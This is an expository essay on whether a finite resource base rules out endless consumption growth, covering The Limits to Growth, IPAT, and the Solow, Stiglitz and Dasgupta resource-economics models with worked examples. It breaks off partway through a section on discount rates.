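# Whether finite resources rule out endless growth in consumption, and what that says about population size

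## The two claims and the terms needed to state them

People have drawn two conclusions from the fact that Earth is finite, and both are called "limits to growth". The first, the finite-system argument, is that a finite resource base cannot support consumption that grows without bound. The second, the population-ceiling claim, is that Earth can support at most some stated number of people. The finite-system argument limits total consumption and leaves open how many people share it. The population-ceiling claim limits the number of people, so it also needs figures for how much each person consumes and how much people can make from each unit of resource.

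Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that food supplies would eventually limit population. Boston (2022), in *Living Within Biophysical Limits*, traces the modern debate to him and says he has so far been wrong. The present dispute is mostly about gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. According to Boston, advocates of "green growth" agree with advocates of "degrowth", who reject growth as a policy goal, that Earth has physical limits. They disagree over whether GDP can keep rising within those limits.

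A quantity is ever-growing if it always rises, and it is unbounded, or "grows without bound", if it eventually passes every level, however high. A quantity that starts at 0 and each year covers half the remaining distance to 100 is ever-growing, yet it never passes 100. Exponential growth, a rise by a constant percentage each year, is unbounded and quickly becomes very large. The doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage, so 2 percent growth doubles a quantity in about 35 years. A finite world leaves room for growth towards a ceiling, so the finite-system argument is about unbounded growth.

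### Stocks, flows, sinks and two ways of counting consumption

A stock is a fixed amount that use depletes. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, worked through the case of chromium ore. Known reserves stood at 775 million tonnes and mines took out 1.85 million tonnes a year, so at that rate the reserves would have lasted about 420 years. But use was growing by 2.6 percent a year. If a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at the rate r, the stock lasts

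T = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r

years, which for chromium comes to 95. Five times as much ore would last 154 years. (Known reserves are only the ore that miners have found and can afford to dig, so the 95 years was never a date for the last tonne.)

A regenerative flow is a supply that nature renews at a limited rate. For example, a society can use the fresh water that runs off the land each year, but to use more than that it needs a new source, such as desalinated sea water, which takes energy and equipment to produce.

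A sink is a limited capacity to absorb waste. According to the 1972 figures, fossil fuels released about 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Roughly half stayed in the air, and the surface water of the oceans took up most of the rest. Meadows and colleagues were sure that Earth could absorb only a limited amount of pollution, but admitted that they did not know what the limit was.

Throughput is the flow of matter and energy that people take from nature, use and return as waste. A stock limits total throughput over time, whereas a regenerative flow or a sink limits throughput in each year.

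Consumption is the goods and services people use. We can measure it in physical units, such as tonnes of steel or litres of milk, or in value, by adding things up at their prices after taking out inflation. A kilogram of croissants sells for much more than a kilogram of flour. GDP is a measure of value, and some spending adds to it while using very little material. *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022) gives fine-art dealing, counselling and gambling as examples. Resource productivity, which is the value of output per unit of resource used, connects the two measures.

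### The accounting identity and IPAT

With these terms, and leaving aside the part of output that goes to investment, one equation ties people, consumption and resources together:

throughput = population × consumption per person ÷ resource productivity

or, in symbols, R = N × c ÷ q. It holds by definition, because q is simply total consumption, N × c, divided by R. Taking logarithms and then rates of change turns the products into sums:

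growth of throughput = growth of population + growth of consumption per person − growth of resource productivity

In the 1960s figures that Meadows and colleagues used, world industrial output rose by 7 percent a year, with 2 points from population growth and 5 from growth in output per person. If resource productivity had stayed constant, throughput would also have risen by 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. To keep throughput flat, resource productivity would have had to rise by 7 percent a year. Growth is slower in Murphy's figures for energy over recent decades. Energy use grows by about 2 percent a year and energy per dollar of output falls by about 1 percent, so world output grows by about 3 percent.

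Suppose that throughput cannot exceed some maximum. Total consumption then cannot exceed that maximum multiplied by q. This is a fixed ceiling only if q also has a ceiling, a premise that the finite-system argument usually leaves unstated. Any ceiling on total consumption applies to the product N × c, so ten billion people could reach it, or one billion people consuming ten times as much each.

Environmental scientists know the same identity as IPAT (impact = population × affluence × technology). If impact means throughput, the technology term is 1 ÷ q. The biologist Barry Commoner blamed about 95 percent of environmental damage on badly chosen technology, and in 1971 he and two co-authors published an equation for pollution as population times production per person times pollution per unit of production. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren disagreed with Commoner, arguing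 that population and affluence mattered as well, and they put his equation into the four letters in a critique they circulated late that year. Holdren (2018), in *A brief history of "IPAT"*, scathingly likens the original discovery to noticing that national product equals population times national product per person.

The jibe applies to IPAT too, in a way. IPAT is an identity, so it cannot be wrong, but it also cannot show by itself which factor is to blame or whether growth must stop. Goff (2025) points out that researchers compute the technology term as what is left after dividing impact by population and affluence. He cites a 1994 objection by Thomas Dietz and Eugene Rosa that this leftover may have little to do with technology as people commonly understand the word. Resource productivity has the same weakness. It rises when engineers make a lighter car, but also when people buy fewer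 cars and more haircuts.

How affluence is measured also matters. Donella Meadows (1995), lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, explained it to newspaper readers as the physical amount of stuff each person uses. Most economists would instead use GDP per person. The technology term is the waste per unit of stuff under her definition, but under the economists' definition it also includes any change in the value of each unit.

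### Boulding's remark and *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known statement of the finite-system argument is a joke attributed to Kenneth Boulding, an English-born American economist, that anyone who thinks exponential growth can continue for ever in a finite world "is either a madman or an economist". Jackson and Victor (2019), in *Unraveling the claims for (and against) green growth*, say he made the remark in evidence to the US Congress in 1973. But Popik (2019), in *Anyone who believes in exponential growth in a finite world is either*, reproduces two passages from a House hearing of that year, and in both of them somebody else is quoting Boulding. One omits both "exponential" and "in a finite world", which makes the claim much cruder. Popik also found the line, already credited to Boulding, in an El Paso newspaper of 8 October 1973. O'Toole (2019), in *Quote*, reports a close match dated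 "Fall 1973" and a partial match from Boulding himself as early as 1953. Boulding probably did make the remark, but it is not known when or where.

The joke began to circulate the year after the book that made the argument famous. The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, businessmen and officials, had started the project behind the book, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Dennis Meadows built a computer model of the world for it. The model tracked population, food, industrial capital, nonrenewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Population grows because more people have more babies, and capital grows because some of what factories make is used to build more factories. Effects come long after their causes. A pollutant may take decades to do harm, and a population keeps growing for a lifetime after families shrink.

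The model computes yearly use of nonrenewable resources as population times use per person. Use per person rises with industrial output per person along an S-shaped curve. In 1970, both were about seven times the world average in the United States. The curve flattens at about the 1970 US level because richer people spend a larger share of any extra income on services. The model treats all nonrenewable resources as a single stock, which in 1970 was large enough to last 250 years at that year's rate of use.

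Meadows and colleagues then ran the model under one set of assumptions after another. These are the main runs.

| Assumptions | What happens |
|---|---|
| No major change (the "standard run") | Resources run down and industry collapses |
| Twice the resources | Pollution ends growth |
| Twice the resources; recycling cuts new resource use per unit of output to a quarter from 1975 | Pollution ends growth |
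| As above, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage ends growth |
| As above, with farm yields also doubled | Pollution ends growth |
| All of the above, with perfect birth control | Soil loss, depletion and pollution strike together |
| Constant population from 1975, no other change | Resources run down and industry collapses |
| Constant population from 1975 and constant capital from 1985 | No collapse, but resource shortages later reduce output |

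In the standard run, growth stops well before 2100. Meadows and colleagues stressed that the runs showed patterns of behaviour, not predictions, and left the vertical scales off their graphs for that reason. The formula for chromium shows why doubling the resources helps so little. If use grows by 4 percent a year (an illustrative rate), a stock that would last 250 years at constant use lasts about 60, and one that would last 500 years lasts about 76. Only one family of runs stays stable with a decent standard of living. It combines steady population and capital with recycling, pollution control, soil conservation, longer-lasting equipment and a shift towards services.

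### The economists' reply

Murphy recounts that economists attacked the book heavily for years, and Boston says their critiques led many policymakers to dismiss it. Their main complaint was that it left out how an economy responds when something becomes scarce. The price rises, buyers use less, firms look for substitutes, and inventors find ways to get more from each tonne. In Murphy's dialogue *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, published on Do the Math, the economist concedes that conventional fossil fuels are finite but immediately points to tar sands, oil shale and shale gas.

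This description of the book is only partly fair. Meadows and colleagues knew the objection and quoted a version of it. In a separate study of a resource like chromium, they did include prices, better mining and substitution, and still found that the ore became prohibitively expensive after 125 years. The S-shaped curve also includes some gain in resource productivity, since rich people's output keeps rising after their resource use levels off. Pooling all nonrenewable resources even makes them perfect substitutes for one another, which is a generous assumption. But the pool does not allow a gradual escape from nonrenewable resources altogether.

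The complaint is much stronger on technical progress. The world model has no general variable for technology. Improvements enter as single steps, such as a cut to one quarter in 1975, and exponential growth eventually cancels a single step. At 7 percent a year, output quadruples in about twenty years, which is enough to cancel that cut. This happens in the run with doubled farm yields, where output grows fourfold and pollution rises again despite the controls. An improvement that continues year after year, however, subtracts from the growth of throughput in the growth form of the identity for as long as it lasts. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, lists a later scenario with doubled resources and exceptionally rapid development and adoption of technology, in which the rising cost of the technology eventually causes declines but not collapse.

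Defenders reply that events have not refuted the model. Murphy writes that comparisons with real data show no significant departure from the runs that collapse this century, and that they rule out the best-case equilibrium. This seems weaker support than it sounds, because those runs mostly collapse around the middle of the century. The data so far therefore test the growth phase, which critics of the book also expected.

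Boulding took neither side. In *On Growth*, Oltmans (1974) asked him whether the Club of Rome had found a real wolf, and he said that it had and that the wolf's name was "Finitude". But he thought nobody could tell how far off it was, because the growth of knowledge matters most and nobody can predict it. To predict what we will know later, he argued, we would have to know it now. He also found practically nothing in the models that was not in Malthus.

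The dispute was partly about which kind of consumption the book meant. Murphy notes that the model tracked physical quantities, not money, and Meadows and colleagues confined their firmest claim to material growth. They allowed that education, art, music, research and anything else that needs no large flow of irreplaceable resources might grow indefinitely. But Boston summarises the book as arguing that long-term exponential growth of GDP is impossible. GDP measures value, so that claim does not follow from the physical one without a further argument.

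### How the two claims became one

The book also did much to conflate the finite-system argument with the population-ceiling claim. In the standard run, births and investment drive growth at the same time, so resource use rises for two reasons, and the curves for population and industry rise and fall on the same graph. Meadows and colleagues described the apparent goal of the world system as more people with more for each of them. They asked in a single question how many people Earth could provide for, at what level of wealth and for how long. Readers can easily come away from the graphs believing that too many people used up the planet.

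The less famous runs show that the two claims are separate. When the team held population constant from 1975 and changed nothing else, income, food and services per person rose sharply, but the resources still ran out. A run with constant capital and a growing population also failed. The stable runs did not yield a maximum population either. Meadows and colleagues wrote that a country in equilibrium could still make its people richer or poorer on average by choosing a different ratio of capital to people, and that other societies might settle the trade-offs differently.

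## The finite-system argument, premise by premise

Without population, the finite-system argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The resource base is finite.
2. Consumption needs resources.
3. Each unit of consumption needs at least some fixed minimum of resources.
4. Therefore, consumption is bounded.

The premise that each unit of consumption must use some fixed minimum of resources usually goes unstated. *Misunderstanding “Infinite Growth”*, from the anarchist think tank C4SS, quotes the British broadcaster David Attenborough's 2013 version of Boulding's joke, which is about "infinite growth in a finite environment". That version mentions a finite environment but leaves out how much each unit of consumption has to use.

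The need for resources is hard to deny. Even a singing lesson requires a teacher who eats and a room that somebody has to build and heat. Economists call a resource essential if output is zero without it, and resources as a whole are surely essential in that sense.

### Why a finite base and a need for resources are not enough

"Every unit of consumption needs some resources" sounds much like "there is some minimum amount of resources that every unit of consumption needs". The second statement is far stronger and does not follow from the first, just as the fact that everybody has a mother does not imply that one person is the mother of everybody.

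Suppose the first unit of consumption takes 1 kilogram of material, the next half a kilogram, the next a quarter, and so on. Every unit needs some material, but n units together take 2 − (1/2)^(n−1) kilograms, which is always less than 2. A finite base of 2 kilograms is therefore enough for any number of units, so consumption can grow without limit. No real economy works like this, but the example shows that the argument is invalid without the premise that each unit needs at least some fixed minimum of resources.

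The economist Joseph Stiglitz made the same point in 1974, using a model of a growing economy with an exhaustible resource. He concluded that limited and necessary resources do not by themselves mean that "the economy must eventually stagnate and then decline" (quoted in Couix 2019, *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production*). In the model, extra capital or technical progress can make up for the dwindling supply.

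The fixed minimum is equivalent to a ceiling on resource productivity. If each unit of consumption needs at least m units of resources, then one unit of resources yields at most 1 ÷ m units of consumption. We can call this ceiling Q. The fixed minimum also makes premise 2 redundant, because anything that needs a fixed minimum of resources needs resources. The argument therefore needs only the finite base and the ceiling Q.

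The floor also has to hold for every kind of consumption, not only for goods like bread, where each loaf needs a certain amount of flour. If even one kind, perhaps recorded music, could yield unlimited value from a fixed amount of resources, total consumption would have no upper bound.

The premise that each unit of consumption requires a fixed minimum of resources is close to a truism when consumption is measured in physical units, because a tonne of steel contains a tonne of matter however it is made. The premise isn't true by definition when consumption is measured in value, so it needs an argument.

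### The stock case

Consider a resource that comes as a fixed stock, S. In any year, consumption equals the amount of the resource used multiplied by that year's productivity, so it is at most the amount used multiplied by Q. Now add up all the years, however many there are. Total use cannot exceed the stock, which gives

total consumption over all time ≤ S × Q.

With a stock of 1,000 units and a highest productivity of 100, people can never consume more than 100,000 units altogether.

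The argument also rules out consuming at any constant level above zero for ever, which is more than most people who use it want to prove. Those 100,000 units would last a thousand years at 100 a year, or ten thousand years at 10 a year, but they would eventually run out. An endless series of yearly amounts can have a finite total only if the amounts eventually shrink towards zero. Robert Solow, the economist who built the standard model of economic growth, made this point in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (1973, published in a journal in 1974). If the productivity of the resource is bounded, he wrote, "the only level of aggregate consumption maintainable for infinite time is zero".

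If resources are a fixed stock, that gives no special reason to prefer a steady economy to a growing one, because a steady economy also uses up the stock, only later. In *The Limits to Growth*, even the scenario with constant population and capital eventually ran short of resources.

Solow then distinguished three cases. If production can do without the resource, the resource adds nothing new to the theory. If production needs the resource and productivity has a ceiling, consumption must end. He called the remaining case, in which production needs the resource but productivity has no upper bound, the interesting one. He built his model on that case, so he accepted premises 1 and 2 and rejected the fixed minimum. Its being interesting is a good reason for a theorist to study the case, but it is not evidence that the world is like that. Couix similarly criticizes Solow and Stiglitz for choosing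 their description of production largely for mathematical convenience and not from a study of how production works.

In the stock case, burning a tonne of coal destroys it as fuel, but a tonne of copper can be used again. If people recover 90 percent of the copper after each use, a mined tonne is used ten times on average, and at 99 percent it is used a hundred times. Recycling therefore raises the productivity of mined metal, but that gain is unlimited only if losses can fall all the way to zero.

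### The flow case

For a regenerative flow, the sum is simpler. If nature supplies at most F units a year, and nobody can store them, then

consumption in any year ≤ F × Q.

This is much gentler than the stock case, since a society could live at the ceiling for ever.

People can exceed a flow for a while by running down whatever produces it, as a fishing fleet does when it catches more fish than are born, but the ceiling still holds on average. Over T years, people cannot use more than the original stock plus everything nature adds, which is S + F × T. Average yearly consumption is therefore at most Q × (F + S ÷ T), and S ÷ T shrinks towards zero as T grows. The economist Partha Dasgupta makes the same point in a footnote in *On Natural Capital* (2026), writing that anyone who supposes demand could exceed nature's regeneration for ever is presuming an infinite biosphere.

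Dasgupta's review of the economics of biodiversity for the UK Treasury contains a careful version of the flow case. Dasgupta (2024), in *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, writes humanity's yearly demand on nature as Ny ÷ α, where N is population, y is GDP per person and α is the GDP that people get from each unit of nature's goods and services. This is the earlier identity R = N × c ÷ q, with α as resource productivity and GDP in place of consumption. Dasgupta compares this demand with G, the rate at which the biosphere regenerates, and relies on an estimate that demand is now about 1.7 times G. Demand can exceed G only because people are running nature down. If both α and G are bounded, so is global output.

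Dasgupta is also unusually frank that a bounded biosphere would not rule out perpetual growth if α could rise without limit. He writes, "So, we need a further argument." He argues that just as no engine can turn all of its heat into work, no technology could turn waste into something that makes no demands on nature. Whether or not the analogy holds, he is right that the conclusion depends on α having a limit.

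Groom and Turk (2021), in *Reflections on the Dasgupta Review on the Economics of Biodiversity*, call the review a deliberate departure from mainstream growth theory, in which technical change and institutions drive endless growth. They say that even most of the prominent growth economists who included the environment left infinite growth possible. They also distinguish Dasgupta's limit to growth from the Club of Rome's, which emphasised the exhaustion of nonrenewable resources.

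F in the proof has to be the largest flow that people will ever obtain, not today's flow. Dasgupta notes that biotechnology can raise what nature supplies, through genetically modified crops or corals that tolerate heat, and that running down ecosystems lowers it. The premise that the base is finite is therefore a claim about all future technology as well as about Earth, and it would need restating if people ever drew on resources from beyond Earth.

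### A stock that never runs out

A finite stock can last forever if society uses less of it each year. If a society has 1,000 units, uses 10 in the first year, and cuts its use by 1 percent every year after that, all its use adds up to 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 units, the whole stock. Each year's use is 1 percent of what is left, so the stock never runs out.

If one unit of the resource yields one unit of consumption at the start, consumption starts at 10 and grows as long as productivity rises by more than 1 ÷ 0.99 − 1, or about 1.01 percent, a year. If productivity rises by 2 percent a year, consumption grows by 1.02 × 0.99 − 1, or 0.98 percent a year, forever. Suppose instead that productivity rises by 2 percent a year only until it reaches 100 times its starting level.

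| Years from the start | Stock left | Yearly consumption, no ceiling | Yearly consumption, productivity capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 366 | 27 | 27 |
| 200 | 134 | 70 | 70 |
| 300 | 49 | 186 | 49 |
| 500 | 6.6 | 1,311 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 172,000 | 0.04 |

Productivity hits the cap after about 233 years. Consumption peaks at about 96 units a year and then falls by 1 percent a year along with resource use. Total consumption over all time comes to about 18,500 units. The proof's upper bound is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 units, but this society falls short of it because it has used nine-tenths of its stock by the time productivity peaks. A more patient society could get closer to 100,000, but not past it, by saving more of the stock for later. Without the cap, total consumption has no limit.

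The two societies are identical for more than two centuries, so during that time nobody in either could tell from the record of rising productivity whether a ceiling lay ahead. Our own record fits a world with a distant ceiling and a world without one equally well.

### Ever-growing, unbounded and exponential

"Infinite growth" can mean growth that never stops or growth that eventually exceeds every limit. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who criticised Solow and Stiglitz, pointed out in 1975 that technology might keep improving without exceeding every limit, because "an increasing sequence may have an upper limit" (quoted in Couix). He was discussing thermodynamic limits on technology, but the same point applies to consumption.

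Suppose a flow of 10 units a year, with productivity that starts at 1 and covers 1 percent of the remaining distance to 3 each year. Consumption grows by 2 percent in the first year and is still growing at about 0.3 percent a year after a century, but it never reaches 30 units a year. The flow case does not rule out a path like this, but the stock case does, because consumption that keeps rising from any level above zero eventually adds up to more than any finite total.

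Dasgupta writes that global output "cannot be increased indefinitely: it is instead bounded". His premises do show that output is bounded, but bounded output could still increase for ever, by smaller and smaller amounts. This mistake matters little for policy, since finance ministers want more than growth that slows almost to nothing. But the flow case does not support the stronger conclusion that growth must stop.

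Unbounded growth need not be exponential either. Suppose that consumption rises each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2 percent of the first year's consumption. It eventually passes every level, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If throughput stays constant, all of the growth has to come from resource productivity, which must rise by these factors:

| Path of consumption on constant throughput | Productivity after 100 years | Productivity after 1,000 years |
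|---|---|---|
| Rises for ever towards 3 times its starting level | 2.3 times | just under 3 times |
| Rises each year by 2 percent of the first year's level | 3 times | 21 times |
| Rises by 2 percent a year, compounded | 7.2 times | about 400 million times |

The last figure gives the argument much of its appeal. If a dollar's worth of output takes a kilogram of material today, then after a thousand years of 2 percent growth it would have to take about 2.5 micrograms. This makes a thousand years of exponential growth implausible, but many people who find it absurd conclude that all growth without bound is absurd. Growth by a fixed yearly amount, equal to 2 percent of today's output, would require a 21-fold improvement over the same period, which is not obviously beyond reach. Boulding's joke was about exponential growth in most of its versions, whereas Attenborough's was about "infinite"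 growth, which covers far more. The fixed minimum does eventually rule out both kinds of growth, but only because it puts a ceiling on productivity, not because the figure seems absurd.

These factors assume that today's throughput can continue. According to Dasgupta, it can't, so productivity first has to rise enough to bring demand down to nature's regeneration rate. He estimates that α rose by about 3.5 percent a year between 1992 and 2014. To close the gap within the ten years to 2030, with GDP still growing at 3.4 percent a year and regeneration still falling at 1.2 percent, α would have had to rise by 10 percent a year. Even with no GDP growth and almost no further damage to nature, it would have had to rise by 5.5 percent a year.

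These figures are rough. The calculation combines trends from different periods. Dasgupta himself says the whole biosphere cannot be added up into one number, and he does so only as an aid to thought. In his figures, α was rising slightly faster than GDP, and the gap widened because nature's capacity was shrinking. The exercise describes a difficult decade and a damaged biosphere, and it does not support the claim that α has a ceiling.

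### A limit without a date

The fixed-minimum premise requires only that productivity have some ceiling, whether that is twice today's level or a trillion trillion times it. The argument is equally valid either way, but only the lower ceiling would give us reason to change economic policy now.

The date depends on the growth rate as well as on the ceiling. If throughput is constant and consumption grows by a compound rate g each year, a ceiling at k times today's productivity binds after

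T = ln k ÷ ln(1 + g)

years. At 2 percent a ceiling of 100 binds after 233 years, and every further factor of ten buys only 116 years more, so a ceiling of a million binds after about 700 years. Even the trillion-trillion-fold ceiling binds after about 2,800. Exponential growth makes the height of the ceiling matter surprisingly little. With growth by a fixed yearly amount, as in the table, a ceiling of 100 would not bind for 4,950 years.

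The limit on consumption is like Boulding's wolf, real but at an unknown distance. Some common rebuttals therefore fail. Showing that no shortage will stop growth this century is important, but it does not refute the argument. Likewise, proving that consumption is bounded does not show whether our grandchildren will be richer than we are.

### The reply that GDP is value, not matter

The most popular reply is that economic growth is growth in value, which is not physical. The Adam Smith Institute's *Of course you can have infinite growth on a finite planet* puts this most plainly, in wording that C4SS attributes to the writer Tim Worstall. He accepts that the planet has a limited number of atoms and that resources are scarce. But he says GDP is value added, not minerals processed, so it is limited by our knowledge of how to add value. C4SS also quotes Patrick Carroll of the Foundation for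 Economic Education, who makes the same case against Attenborough, and the book *Superabundance* (2022), in which Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley write that there are "virtually infinite ways to arrange those atoms".

This reply denies that each unit of consumption requires a fixed minimum of resources. It accepts that the resource base is finite, and it need not deny that consumption uses resources. It succeeds against Attenborough's version of the argument, because a limit on matter doesn't imply a limit on value without a further premise that he never states.

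But the reply doesn't show that the further premise is false. Worstall ends by asking how a limit on the amount of stuff could limit something that isn't stuff. A limit on seats can limit a theatre's takings, even though takings are money. If a theatre has 500 seats and can never sell a ticket for more than £200, it can never take more than £100,000 in a night. Without a top price, the number of seats would not limit the takings. In the same way, the difference between value and matter leaves open whether there is a highest value that people can get from a unit of matter.

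Appealing to knowledge does not help much either, because knowledge could grow for ever while each discovery adds less than the one before, as in the path that rises for ever towards 3. A huge number of possible arrangements also does not guarantee unlimited value, just as there are infinitely many fractions between 0 and 1 but none is bigger than 1. For the reply to work, for any level of value, however high, some arrangement would have to exceed it, even after people had enjoyed all the earlier ones.

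C4SS objects instead that Carroll never defines "value". It could mean a thing's price or its usefulness, and one can change without the other. This is a fair complaint, since nobody can say whether a quantity has a limit without knowing what the quantity is. The article's further argument, that better use of resources lowers costs and therefore prices and GDP, is less convincing. It may be true of GDP in current money. But if croissants become cheaper and people eat just as many, inflation-adjusted GDP stays the same.

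Economists have debated this more carefully without settling it. In 1979 Stiglitz challenged "resource pessimists" to show that the prospects for better technology were bleak. Georgescu-Roegen, invited to comment on Stiglitz's conference paper, replied that the same service may sometimes take less matter or energy, but that even this has a limit, unless we believe the economy is on its way to "an earthly Garden of Eden". Stiglitz was shifting the burden of proof to the other side, and Georgescu-Roegen was mostly mocking the idea that there is no limit. Couix concludes that neither side proved its claim.

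## Replacing exhaustible resources with capital and technical progress

In 1974 one issue of the *Review of Economic Studies* carried three papers about an economy that needs an exhaustible resource but has no ceiling on resource productivity. Solow wrote one, Stiglitz another, and Dasgupta and the economist Geoffrey Heal the third. Decades later, Dasgupta argued that there is a ceiling. Couix quotes Solow's admission that, like everyone else, he had been "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth*. Solow said that reading it led him to see what economic theory had to offer on the subject.

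As yearly use of the stock shrinks towards zero in these models, either capital or technical progress has to make up for it. Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment that people make.

### The Cobb-Douglas production function

A production function is a formula for the output that given inputs yield. Solow and Stiglitz used one named after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas:

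Y = K^a × R^b × L^(1 − a − b)

Y is the value of yearly output, K is capital, R is the amount of the resource used in the year and L is labour. Each exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. For example, if a = 0.30 and b = 0.05, 1 percent more capital raises output by 0.3 percent, and 1 percent more of the resource raises it by 0.05 percent.

The exponents are also shares of income. Competing firms buy a resource until the last unit adds as much to output as it costs. Under this formula the last unit adds b × Y ÷ R, so firms spend a total of b × Y on the resource, which is 5 percent of output however much they use. Economists can therefore estimate the exponents from national accounts. Groth (2015) reports in the lecture notes *Natural resources and economic growth* that capital's exponent is many times the resource's.

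If the resource's exponent is small, an economy can produce a lot with very little of the resource. With b = 0.05 and the other inputs unchanged, halving the resource lowers output by 3.4 percent, and cutting it by 99 percent lowers output by 21 percent. An economy that used a millionth of the original amount would still produce half as much as before, and ten times as much capital would bring output back to its original level. With none of the resource, output is zero, so the resource is essential, but output per unit of it can rise without limit. Among functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, only Cobb-Douglas, whose elasticity is exactly one, has both properties, and Groth says that is why economists studied it so intensively.

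### Solow's result and Hartwick's rule

Solow assumed a constant population, no technical progress, and capital that never wears out. He looked for the highest consumption per person that every generation could have, a goal he linked to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare.

Two rules give the answer. Owners of a mine can leave a tonne in the ground, or they can sell it and invest the money. They will do some of each only if the resource's price rises as fast as capital earns a return (Hotelling's rule, after the economist Harold Hotelling). The price is b × Y ÷ R and the return on capital is a × Y ÷ K, so

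growth of Y − growth of R = a × Y ÷ K.

Under the other rule, society invests all its income from the resource, b × Y, and consumes the rest. Solow noticed that this gives the highest lasting consumption, and John Hartwick generalised the result in 1977, so economists call it Hartwick's rule. Capital then grows by b × Y a year. Output grows by a times the growth of capital plus b times the growth of the resource, which gives

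growth of Y = a × (b × Y ÷ K) + b × (growth of Y − a × Y ÷ K) = b × growth of Y.

Since b is less than one, output Y must stay constant. Consumption also stays constant, society invests the same amount every year, and capital grows linearly.

The remaining question is whether the resource lasts. To keep output constant, resource use has to be proportional to K^(−a/b), which in the example is K^(−6). Suppose yearly output is 100, capital starts at 300, and society consumes 95 and invests 5 every year.

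| Years from the start | Capital | Yearly resource use (first year's rate = 100) | Total used so far, in years of use at the first rate | Output per unit of resource (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 450 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 11 |
| 60 | 600 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 64 |
| 120 | 900 | 0.14 | 11.95 | 729 |
| 540 | 3,000 | 0.0001 | just under 12 | 1,000,000 |

On these assumptions, total resource use never exceeds 12 years' worth at the initial rate, so a stock that would run out in 12 years at constant use can support constant consumption forever.

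This works only if capital's exponent is larger than the resource's. If both were 0.05, resource use would fall in proportion to 1 ÷ K. After 540 years the society would have used 138 years' worth of the resource at the initial rate, and total use would eventually exceed any stock, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number. Hartwick's rule therefore doesn't guarantee constant consumption forever, because a society with equal exponents could follow it and keep consumption constant for a long time, but then run out of the resource.

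In Solow's solution, the starting stock of capital matters far more than the stock of the resource. With the example's exponents, doubling capital raises the highest sustainable consumption by 20 percent, compared with 4 percent for doubling the resource. According to *Natural resources and economic growth*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, if two economies have the same resource stock, the one with less capital should extract faster at first, so rapid extraction in a poor country need not be a sign of reckless management.

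FAO reports a proof by Dasgupta and Heal that if constant consumption is feasible in this model, rising consumption is feasible too, provided that people save enough early on. With exponents of 0.30 and 0.05, consumption can grow without bound from a finite stock and without new technology, but only about as fast as the cube root of time, so each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

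The weak point is the assumption that capital never wears out. If 5 percent of it wore out each year, then once capital reached 2,000, after 340 years on the path in the table, replacing worn-out equipment would take the whole output of 100 and leave nothing to consume. According to Groth's summary of the model, constant consumption per person without technical progress requires zero wear and zero population growth as well as the right exponents. Real capital does wear out, so the case for lasting consumption, let alone endless growth, has to rest on technical progress.

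### Stiglitz's condition and what it assumes

Stiglitz let population grow at a constant rate n and multiplied output by a factor that grows at a constant rate λ, which stands for technical progress of every kind. He found that society can maintain consumption per person if and only if

n < λ ÷ b.

The ratio λ ÷ b appears because a gain of λ in total output is equivalent to a gain of λ ÷ b in the usefulness of each unit of the resource. When the exponent b is 0.05, it takes a very large increase in the resource to match a small increase in output. If population grows 1 percent a year, progress of just over 0.05 percent a year is enough.

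The same algebra gives the steady growth rate. If output and capital grow at the same rate, and society uses up a fraction u of the remaining stock each year, then

growth of consumption per person = (λ − b × n − b × u) ÷ (1 − a).

With technical progress of 1 percent a year, population growth of 1 percent and resource depletion of 2 percent, consumption per person grows by about 1.2 percent a year. If the economy needed no resource (b = 0, with capital's exponent unchanged), consumption per person would grow by about 1.4 percent. Running down an essential resource forever therefore lowers growth by about a fifth of a percentage point. In the formula, slower depletion also means faster long-run growth, because the resource input then shrinks more slowly.

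These results look much less comforting in terms of the resource itself. Progress of 1 percent a year, divided by an exponent of 0.05, amounts to resource-saving progress of 20 percent a year. After a century, one tonne would do the work of almost half a billion tonnes today. Historical gains have been large but far slower. According to FAO, the services people got from a tonne of coal rose tenfold between 1907 and 1957, about 4.7 percent a year. Groth cites a fall in the coal needed to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity from nearly seven pounds in 1900 to less than one in the 1960s, about 3 percent a year.

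A Cobb-Douglas function makes no distinction between kinds of technical progress. One percent a year of general progress is equivalent to about 1.5 percent a year of labour-saving progress (1 ÷ 0.65), or to 20 percent a year of resource-saving progress, so a modeller can assume the first without believing in the last. Faster accounting software, for example, has the same effect in the model as technology that makes oil go further. This matters little while resource use changes little, but over centuries of decline it is a very strong assumption, and Stiglitz's result depends mostly on it.

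Stiglitz knew that the model had a limited range. In a chapter of Smith's collection *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), he called it obvious that "continued exponential growth is impossible", if only because people would eventually outweigh the Earth. He set aside that problem and any long-run limits from thermodynamics to focus on the more immediate future. For a natural resource to pose a serious problem, he wrote, it must be scarce relative to current use, impossible to renew or recycle, and essential, with no substitute available or possible to develop. There must also be a point beyond which people cannot use the resource more efficiently, and for the problem to be urgent, we must be near that point.

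### Why an impatient society may let consumption fall

Solow's path shows what is feasible, which may differ from what people would choose. Economists often suppose that a society weighs the well-being of later generations less, by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. This percentage is the discount rate. A society that maximises the discounted total follows the rule

growth of consumption = (return on capital − discount rate) ÷ η,

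where η measures how strongly people dislike unequal consumption over time. Saving is worthwhile as long as capital earns more than the discount rate.

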